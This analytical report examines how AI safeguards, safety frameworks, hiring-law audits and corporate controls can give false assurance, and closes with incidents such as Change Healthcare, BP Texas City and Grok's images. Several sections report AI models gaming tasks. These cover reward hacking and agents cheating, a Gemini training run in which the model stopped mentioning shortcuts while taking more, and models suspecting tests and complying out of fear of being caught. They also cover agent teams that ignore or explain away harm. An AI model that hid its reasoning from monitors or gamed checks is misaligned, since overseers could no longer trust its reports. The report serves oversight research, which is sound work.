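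Forrester calls these safeguards a control that customers depend on but don't operate. A hospital that assessed Fable 5 in July was relying on different settings by September, although the hospital had changed nothing.

The classifiers were not designed to address most other harms, such as biased hiring. Fable 5 answers a recruiter's request directly, and its strong safeguards against weapons are not evidence that the answer will be fair.

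Google's reported safeguard tests are similarly concentrated. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four kinds of severe risk: weapons, cybersecurity, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to models that pursue goals of their own. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the new model's abilities in three areas of misuse, including manipulation, but its chapter on whether the misuse safeguards hold up has sections only on cybersecurity and weapons. A developer can reasonably skip safeguard tests in an area where it judges the model too weak to be dangerous. But Google's assessment of the model's ability to manipulate doesn't show that it tested a safeguard against manipulation and found it effective.

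Outside testers concentrate on similar areas. Gray Swan lists 54 models for each of its tests on chemical and biological weapons, but only 20 for its test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of those runs, and its figure for chemical weapons was 5.7%. These figures don't measure the relative size of the two problems, because a jailbreak requires someone who wants a weapon, while anyone who gives an agent a task may encounter cheating. Cheating will happen far more often, but will usually do far less damage each time.

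### The argument for layers

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends defence in depth. It argues that each safeguard has known limits, so combining several makes it less likely that a single failure will lead to serious harm.

Google describes five kinds of measure for Gemini 4 Argon: training the model, safeguards that act during use, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, controls on the model's own actions, and special access for trusted users. These measures differ a good deal, so they should share fewer weaknesses than two similar filters would. For example, an analyst who reviews an account a day later sees 200 earlier requests as well as the one that got through.

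*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues that system-level safeguards, which developers put around a model, do not yet provide meaningful assurance. One could accept this and still want these safeguards, because they can reduce risk a great deal even if no one can reliably say how much remains.

More testing of the same kind probably wouldn't fill that gap. In Utah's acne pilot, a clean record over 500 patients puts an upper limit on the error rate, because later patients will probably resemble earlier ones. By contrast, if a model withstands 3,000 known attacks, its failure rate against attacks of those kinds is probably below 0.1%, but a determined attacker will look for a kind that nobody has tried. Each universal jailbreak in AISI's record is a single technique that works against all the layers that were supposed to stop it.

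A developer can fairly say that its layers of safeguards have made certain attacks take much more effort, but the tests don't support the claim that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon.

### Fewer words about cheating

Some controls improve a model's measured results without improving its behaviour. Google published an unusually clear example in October 2026, in material released with Gemini 4 Argon.

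Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers read it, usually with the help of another AI model, to check for misbehavior such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut. For example, the model might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty if it stopped either taking shortcuts or writing about them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

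Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a model that became less likely to mention its shortcuts over the course of training. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

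As a rough reconstruction from these figures, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start of training and that the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

A manager who tracked the words would have reported a 61% improvement while the behaviour got worse. Even the number of openly mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about a tenth. (Words can become rarer faster than cases do, if the model still mentions a shortcut but says less about it.)

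Google did a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were hidden from the process that gave the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional shortcuts, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. The run was also small and was not part of training any model that Google released.

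The accident matters beyond that one run because other controls also depend on the model's written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning to stop it before it does harm. AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Penalizing the reasoning would add to the problem by teaching the model to leave out what the monitor needs to read. In Google's run, examining the solutions alone would have revealed the 26% rise.

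### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Companies increasingly give work to teams of AI agents, and an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five Claude models, and then tested whether various controls would eliminate the difference in behavior.

In the first task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much of each goal to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people,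 at an average cost of $1,445 or more. Staying within $1,000 meant treating at most 14 and missing at least half the cases.

Each team had nine agents running on the same model. One acted as project manager and split the job into eight modules, and the other eight wrote one module each. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

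The second task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company that tested a Mythos team only on the news task would have had no warning of what happened with sepsis.

Most of the obvious remedies failed. Srinivasan and colleagues gave each coder its own reviewer, then had the coders review one another, then had the manager review everyone, but none of this reliably closed the gap, even when they told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not work either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

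Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked for three of the five models in the sepsis task. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work helped modestly and inconsistently. Only combining the two measures worked reliably, and even then Opus 4.6 fell about 8 points short on the news task.

The table gives the sepsis results for all five models combined, as the percentage-point increase in the share of cases caught compared with the ordinary team. The last column shows how much of each gain remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

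| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Lead and specification | 32 | 12 |

Most of the lead's benefit disappears in the last column, while the specification's benefit hardly changes. The lead therefore seems to work by ensuring that somebody runs the finished program and repairs it. Agents in ordinary teams did this less often, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification makes each coder more cautious about its own module. That would explain why the lead and the specification work well together, although their combined gain of 32 points is less than the 42-point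 sum of their separate gains.

The method behind this finding has a weakness, because the researchers told the AI model that assessed the transcripts how each run had turned out. That model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recorded which agents had tested, noticed or fixed something. It had to quote evidence, which helps, but knowing that the program missed most of the sepsis cases may have made it more likely to find neglect. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

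"Safer" also has a narrow meaning here, because a program that treated everybody, at $4,000 a patient, would get a perfect safety score. The lead and the specification made the teams more cautious, which was probably right when a missed case was fatal, but they did not necessarily make the programs any better at recognising sepsis.

In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with harmful aims such as getting around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than the single agent. These differences were smaller with most of the other models.

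The most useful result for partial rollouts is that adding eight reviewers achieved less than appointing a lead, which took only one change to a coder's instructions. The reviewers would look more impressive in a list of controls, but a company that counted its review steps would have learned very little about how safe the program was. Under risk-management standards, each accepted gap should have a named owner, and the results from these teams suggest that someone should own the finished product as well.

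### Chosen tasks and suspicious models

Srinivasan and colleagues chose the sepsis and news tasks because earlier research had found a gap in them. This is a sensible way to study remedies, but the size of the gap in these tasks is a poor estimate of its size in ordinary work. The goals were also impossible to meet together, whereas a real manager might have changed the budget. All the models were Anthropic's, so the remedies may work differently on other companies' models.

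Developers can only test for problems that someone has already thought of. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, which could make that reasoning less trustworthy. No one knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

Models also suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model that behaves well under observation may behave differently when it is not being watched. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model wondered whether to break an instruction not to use code. It reasoned that there was no penalty and that perhaps nobody would know, then realised that the code would be seen and decided to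 comply. Its compliance seems to have depended partly on expecting to be caught.

Google DeepMind's researchers have tried to make their tests harder for models to recognise. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes the usual test settings as often unrealistic, and notes that a model may misbehave in them because it is following instructions or playing a role. The researchers instead use honeypots, which give a model a realistic opportunity to do something that an honest model would have no reason to do, such as tampering with the monitor that reads its reasoning. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. This result is reassuring to the extent that Argon believed the opportunity was real.

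A model may behave differently if its input looks like a test, but this matters less for tests of filters. A separate classifier that screens requests for weapons content will flag the same text whether it comes from a tester or an attacker. The jailbreak results are therefore more trustworthy in this respect than the results about models' own behavior, at least where the protection comes from the classifier and not from the model's refusal.

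None of these tests measures harm. For a chemical attack to happen, someone has to want to carry one out, get past the safeguards, receive advice that is correct and more useful than what they could find elsewhere, obtain the materials, and carry out the attack. A jailbreak test measures only how hard it is to get past the safeguards. AISI's 40-fold increase would be the same whether ten people or ten thousand were trying to misuse the model, although the number of attacks it prevented would differ. Developers monitor accounts after launch, so they could provide some of the missing information by publishing how many accounts sought help with weapons, how many of those got a useful answer before anybody noticed, and how long it took to shut them down.

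## What audits and surveys find behind the claims

Most outsiders can't test a company's hiring software or internal agents the way they can test public chatbots, so they mostly rely on what the company publishes, such as a policy, a pledge or an audit summary. Researchers and auditors who compare these claims with other evidence usually find less in place than the claims suggest. But some of their methods would give low scores even to organisations that were doing everything they said.

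### Structure for show

The idea that organisations adopt structures for appearance comes from sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations set up departments and procedures partly because society expects them to. The expected structures make it easier to get money, staff and goodwill, whether or not they help with the work. Following the procedures strictly might get in the way of the work, so organisations keep them separate from daily activity, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Organisations also avoid close inspection, and people assume in good faith that others are doing their jobs.

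A company can give false assurance without anyone lying. It might appoint a head of responsible AI because investors ask about the subject. She writes a review procedure, and the product teams fill in her form the day before each launch. The investors, the board and perhaps the head of responsible AI herself can all believe that the company reviews its AI systems.

American civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Lauren Edelman's 1992 study of 346 organisations described how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which visibly showed effort but left managers a good deal of freedom. She and her colleagues later examined 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked. Employers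 had therefore helped define what obeying the law meant. Something similar could happen with AI, since California's SB 53 and the EU's code build on frameworks that the companies designed.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished two kinds of decoupling. Suppose a bank requires employees to review every loan application that its AI system rejects. If they skip half the reviews, the bank isn't carrying out its policy. If they do every review but rely on an explanation from the AI that has little to do with how it reached its decision, the bank is carrying out its policy, but the policy doesn't serve its aim. An auditor who checks for signatures will catch the skipped reviews but not the useless ones. Bromley and Powell expected the second kind to become more common, because outside monitoring pushes organisations to carry out their written policies.

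### Twelve safety frameworks, scored as documents

For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The score for each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the subject, to 100%, if its treatment of the subject was exemplary.

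Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The weakest part of risk treatment was what SaferAI calls "assurance processes", which are measures against loss of control that should give positive evidence that a model is safe when security and filters are not enough. OpenAI scored 30% on these, and the others scored between 0% and 22%. OpenAI did best partly because it listed what such evidence should show, for example that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, though the list doesn't include a way to show it.

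The scores are low partly because SaferAI used its own earlier proposal to adapt its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. A score of 34% therefore shows how far a framework falls short of SaferAI's ideal. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. The comparison between companies is more informative. A developer could score 54%, three times the median, just by copying the best provision on each criterion from the other frameworks.

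SaferAI acknowledges that it scored companies' documents, not their conduct. Its scores would therefore be too low for a company with strong private practices and a short framework, and too high for one that wrote a good framework and ignored it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version, published the following month, no longer contained them.

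The criteria are also poor at detecting policies that don't serve their aim. A developer could get a high score for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would stay below it.

Vague wording may be a bigger problem than broken promises. Many of the frameworks used phrases such as the company "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", which made these commitments almost impossible to violate. None gave a measurable limit for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, so even exact test results like Gray Swan's would not count as a pass or a failure.

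The AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their policies. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies using public evidence and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five got D or D−. No company got above D on existential safety, the part of the index closest to SaferAI's "assurance processes".

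The two assessments rank Meta differently. SaferAI put it just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework sets out more explicit threat scenarios and firmer plans for monitoring models after release. The Index, which also counts evidence such as safety research and published test results, put Meta well behind. SaferAI's scores are a better guide to what a company has committed to do, and the Index is a better guide to what it does, although the Index's letter grades are still a panel's judgements.

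### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored four.

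Far fewer companies met the information-sharing criteria that required more than membership in a forum. All 16 belonged to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for giving the government non-public information.

The worst results were for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Either figure is weak evidence of bad security, because a zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its weights. Eight companies also scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is not a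 good excuse there, because a reward can't attract reports if outsiders don't know about it.

Some scores were too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but eight of the companies got full marks even though their models produced neither. Several companies met 11 of the 30 indicators, and for any of these that made no images or audio, four of the 11 came from this promise. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Small differences between companies mean little, because the two researchers who separately scored each item agreed 76% of the time before discussion, and two people guessing at the same overall rates would have agreed about half the time.

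Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments met, on public evidence | Safety framework score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The companies rank in a similar order in both assessments, but their scores are very different. Researchers found that OpenAI had met 83% of its commitments to the White House, while its safety framework scored 33%. OpenAI could accurately have cited the first figure to customers, and a critic the second. Neither figure measures how much of the risk from OpenAI's models its safeguards remove.

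### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent audit of certain automated tools that employers use to screen applicants. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. By a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

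For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for 391 employers' documents about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, of 19 published audits in the first six months.

The roughly 95% of employers that did not visibly comply were not necessarily breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool's output decides the matter alone, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's, and the employer judges whether it does. If two companies use the same software, and one ranks candidates by its score while the other tells managers to treat the score as one factor among several, only the first needs an audit. Other employers may not have used such software, or may have sent their notices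 by email. The researchers could count employers that visibly complied but could not say that any of the others had not, a problem they call "null compliance".

Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Withholding bad results would be rational, since the researchers put the highest possible fine at $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost much more. For example, if 40 of 100 employers had bad ratios and posted nothing, and ten of the other 60 posted their good ones, the public would see ten clean audits.

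The law also sets no limit on bias. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by posting the audit, while one with a ratio of 0.95 is in breach if it posts nothing. The first employer may still be violating federal discrimination law. The law is close to Bromley and Powell's second case, because even perfect compliance might leave hiring as biased as before. Supporters expected publicity to correct this by letting applicants avoid unfair employers, but applicants can do that only if they find the audits.

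In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that state auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The auditors could call these only potential violations, for the same reason that the students could not count any, but they found much more to investigate than the city had.

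The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When the auditors made 12 test calls to complain, the city directed only three to the right place. DiNapoli said in a statement reposted by 100percentbronx (2025) that applicants often don't know an AI tool is screening them. Those applicants would have seen no reason to complain. An official who judged the law by its complaints would therefore have thought almost every employer was obeying it.

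### Policies and shortcuts at large companies

Ordinary companies publish much less about their AI controls than AI developers do, so most of the evidence about them comes from surveys. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) said its September survey showed AI deployment outpacing oversight. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said their company couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems. So at least 24% said their company had a policy but couldn't tell whether some agents were operating outside it.

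In the most quoted result, 47% of AI decision-makers surveyed knew their organisation had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster (also reported by Gonzalez, 2026, in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). With 202 people, random error alone would make this figure uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

How serious this is depends on how often these companies skipped the process, which may have been once or every week. A company that skips it for only 1% of its AI deployments has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in 60 deployments. The 47% figure is therefore compatible with a process that nearly always works, although a company is probably most tempted to skip the review when a product is important and late. The true share could also be higher, since the decision-makers could report only what they knew about and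 were willing to admit.

EY has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a service, *Know Your AI* (2023), that it says will strengthen AI accountability. Jackson and McLain wrote up the survey in *AI governance has entered its next phase* (2026), and one of them helps lead EY's work on AI in assurance. This is a reason to be careful with the finding that most favors EY's business, that formal assurance reviews uncovered problems at 92% of the companies that used them. The survey doesn't show how serious the problems were. But Neely also reports that the reviews changed deployment decisions, which purely ceremonial reviews would not do. He suggests that companies ask when a review last changed such a decision, since "never" probably means that nobody has tested the process.

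Larger surveys have had similar results. EY and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 business and government leaders about AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of the organisations, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Even if all of the 6% were among the 41%, 35% of the organisations would still let agents make or approve such decisions without all three abilities.

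Boards seem to approve AI spending before they decide how to govern it. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports on a survey of 950 business leaders by Grant Thornton, another firm that sells audits and advice. In the survey, 75% of boards had approved major AI investments and 48% had set no expectations for governing AI. If both figures describe the same boards, at least 23% had approved major investments without setting those expectations.

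These surveys measure what executives say about their own companies. They are good evidence that many executives know about gaps, and an executive who admits to a gap isn't falsely assured about it. The people at risk of false assurance are those who hear only that 98% of large companies have a policy. Checking whether the executives who report no gaps are right would require a test, such as placing a harmless unauthorised agent in the systems of companies that say they can detect one.

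### Who wants the seal

A visible sign of safety can overstate protection. Worse, it can attract the organisations that deserve it least, an effect economists call adverse selection. This happens because a business that customers already trust has little need for such a sign.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) examined privacy seals from TRUSTe, then the best-known provider, which websites displayed to show that they respected privacy. Based on independent tests for spam and harmful downloads, 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites, so a visitor who chose a site because of its seal was about twice as likely to end up at an untrustworthy one. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which have more opportunities to misbehave and more reason to want a seal.

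The outcome depends on two ratios, how much more readily bad sites apply and how much more often they fail the check:

odds that a sealed site is bad = odds that any site is bad × (bad sites' application rate ÷ good sites') × (bad sites' pass rate ÷ good sites')

By Edelman's figures, bad sites were about 2.2 times as likely as good ones to have a seal. If bad sites were five times as likely to apply, a check that every good site passed would have to reject more than 80% of bad applicants before a seal made a site more likely to be good. TRUSTe's checks were evidently not that strict. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of skipping the promised annual recheck more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

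A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that sites carrying it were slightly more likely to be trustworthy. British firms with Cyber Essentials make far fewer insurance claims than firms without it. So a certificate backed by a proper check can attract better performers rather than worse ones.

The AI evidence shows no clear case yet of the adverse selection Edelman found. First-round signers of the White House commitments averaged 69% and second-round signers 45%, which is the opposite pattern, though the scores measure disclosure more than safety. In New York, employers with good ratios were probably more willing to post them. But the conditions that produced Edelman's result would be easy to recreate. A cheap badge for AI agents, based on the vendor's own answers, would be worth most to an unknown vendor that couldn't pass a real test.

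### Something to be held to

Defenders of public commitments reasonably reply that a public claim gives outsiders something to hold a company to. The FTC could act against TRUSTe because TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every site each year. Because xAI had published its draft, people noticed that it had dropped its thresholds. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies only because those companies had signed a text. Paul Christiano made the same argument in 2023 as part of his case for responsible scaling policies.

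Some evidence suggests that scoring companies helps. Wang and colleagues describe a study of an index that has ranked technology companies on users' rights since 2015. The study's author read internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index gave campaigners simple, newsworthy information that strengthened their movements. The index may or may not have changed what the companies did.

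Structures set up partly for show can also change outcomes. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared the diversity programmes of 708 American workplaces with the later make-up of their management. Programmes that made particular people responsible for results, such as a committee or a full-time employee, were followed by the broadest gains for women and black employees. Training managers about bias did much less. Both kinds of programme would look equally good in an annual report. These workplaces did better when somebody had the job of checking the result, as did the AI coding teams that improved when one agent became safety lead.

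Accountability falls hardest on the companies that make the most specific commitments. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A company that promised a jailbreak success rate below 1% could measurably break that promise, so it would be much easier to fine than one that promised safeguards "as appropriate". SaferAI's scores create the opposite incentive by marking down vague language, but a low score does a company less harm than a lawsuit.

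Wang and colleagues recommend that governments specify in each commitment, from the start, what evidence would show that a company had kept it. Companies would report after about six months on what they had done and whether they had changed anything because of the commitment. Local Law 144 already required employers to publish evidence, but it let them decide whether the requirement applied to them. A better rule would require every employer that uses screening software to disclose it, even if the employer believes it needs no audit. Inspectors could then check a sample of the exemptions instead of waiting for applicants to complain about software they don't know exists.

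## Incidents in which the gap lay outside the controls

The auditors who checked New York's hiring law could rarely say whether a missing bias audit had harmed anyone, but after a serious incident, investigators can start from the harm and work back to the controls. Change Healthcare, BP and xAI all had safety or security rules, and people were harmed where those rules didn't reach. A fourth case, a test of chatbots' answers about voting, shows that the first gap anyone notices may not explain what went wrong.

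### Change Healthcare's unprotected portal

Change Healthcare processes insurance claims and payments for American pharmacies, doctors and hospitals. UnitedHealth Group, which bought it in October 2022, required multi-factor login throughout the company. Change's experts had published articles in 2022 urging the health sector to improve its security, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024).

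On 12 February 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to log in to one remote-access portal at UnitedHealth's subsidiary Change Healthcare that had no second authentication factor. They moved through Change's systems and copied data, and nine days later they encrypted the systems so that Change could not use them. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, described the attack to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024).

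UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom (Southwick, 2024). Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some small medical practices struggled to pay their staff. By late April the company had advanced more than $6.5 billion to providers in early payments and interest-free loans. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* gives the estimate at the time of how many people were affected. UnitedHealth later put the number at about 190 million.

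Anyone who read the company's policy would have believed that a stolen password was not enough to get in. Witty didn't explain in his written testimony why this portal was an exception or who knew about it. If a manager had approved the exception and set a date for ending it, the portal would have been an accepted gap that lasted too long. If nobody knew, the policy gave false assurance.

Senator Ron Wyden said the company could have stopped the hack with "cybersecurity 101", according to Medical Economics' *Change Healthcare CEO Witty apologizes for effects of massive cyberattack* (2024). He is probably right about this login, but a determined gang might still have tricked an employee into giving up the second code, or found another way in. A control inside the network that detected the intruders during the nine days before the encryption could have limited the damage however they got in.

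One late control did work. UnitedHealth cut Change off from its other networks on 21 February, and Witty said there was no evidence that the attack had spread to them. Report on Patient Privacy (2024) quotes him telling the senators that this had "contained the blast radius to just Change". That is true of the infected computers, but the attack also harmed clinics outside Change, which couldn't get paid.

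### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency releases, whose stack opened into the air. About 7,600 gallons escaped in under two minutes, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour.

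BP then paid for an independent review under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, distinguished personal safety from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. The panel found that BP mistook the improvement for a sign that process safety was acceptable, which created "a false sense of confidence".

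A hypothetical example shows why the mistake is easy to make. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 2% yearly chance of an explosion. Better boots and handrails cut the injuries to 10, while neglected maintenance raises the chance of an explosion to 4%. The injury count is the refinery's only regular safety figure, so the refinery appears safer even though its worst risk has doubled. Ten years without an explosion wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the refinery would have an 82% chance of that at the old risk and a 66% chance at the new one.

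The regulator's inspections had a similar gap. CSB criticised the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration for concentrating them on sites with high injury rates, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* (2007).

Not everyone at BP felt safe. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007), the CSB's summary of its findings, says that both executives and local managers had known of serious process safety problems since 2002. A 2004 survey of the refinery found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The site's 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". These warnings are hard to reconcile with the idea that injury figures had made the company complacent. Perhaps the figures mainly reassured people far from the refinery,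 or gave executives a respectable reason to discount the warnings while they cut budgets.

The tower had instruments and alarms, but several had failed. By 1 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, while the gauge in the control room showed less than nine feet and falling. One high-level alarm had sounded early that morning, but a second never sounded.

CSB concluded that a flare, which burns off released gas, would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. Since 1977, the refinery's own standards had banned new blowdown stacks and said that existing drums should be connected to a flare or closed system when the refinery made major changes to a unit. CSB noted in a recommendation to the regulator that the refinery later replaced this drum and made major changes to the unit's capacity without connecting the drum to either. Investigator Mark Kaszniak also said the accident probably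 wouldn't have happened if the refinery had thoroughly implemented the 14-element federal process safety standard.

Moving the work trailers would have been much cheaper and could have saved many of the lives, though it would not have prevented the explosion. All 15 people died in or near the trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum, and nobody had evacuated the trailers before the restart.

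### Grok's images and xAI's list of risks

xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 dealt with two broad kinds of risk. One was malicious use, chiefly help with weapons of mass destruction or with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The other was loss of control over AI.

In late December 2025, xAI's social network, X, made it easy for users to edit posted photographs with Grok, xAI's model. Many users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some did the same with pictures of children. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

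The campaign group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million, so its figure for children rests on about 100 images. Random error alone makes that figure uncertain by about a fifth either way. The group also didn't examine the users' requests, so the three million may include pictures of people who don't exist. The harm is very large even on the lower estimate.

The images fell outside the framework's two categories, so xAI could have followed the framework in full and prevented none of them. California's SB 53 would not have counted them as a catastrophic risk either. Under the safety chapter of the EU's code, however, which xAI had signed, developers are supposed to look for risks to fundamental rights.

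xAI can't have been unaware of the danger. Its acceptable use policy already prohibited sexualising children and depicting people pornographically. Consumer groups had asked American authorities in August 2025 to investigate the "spicy" setting in Grok's image generator. xAI had therefore recognised the harm in its rules for users but left it out of its framework for severe risks.

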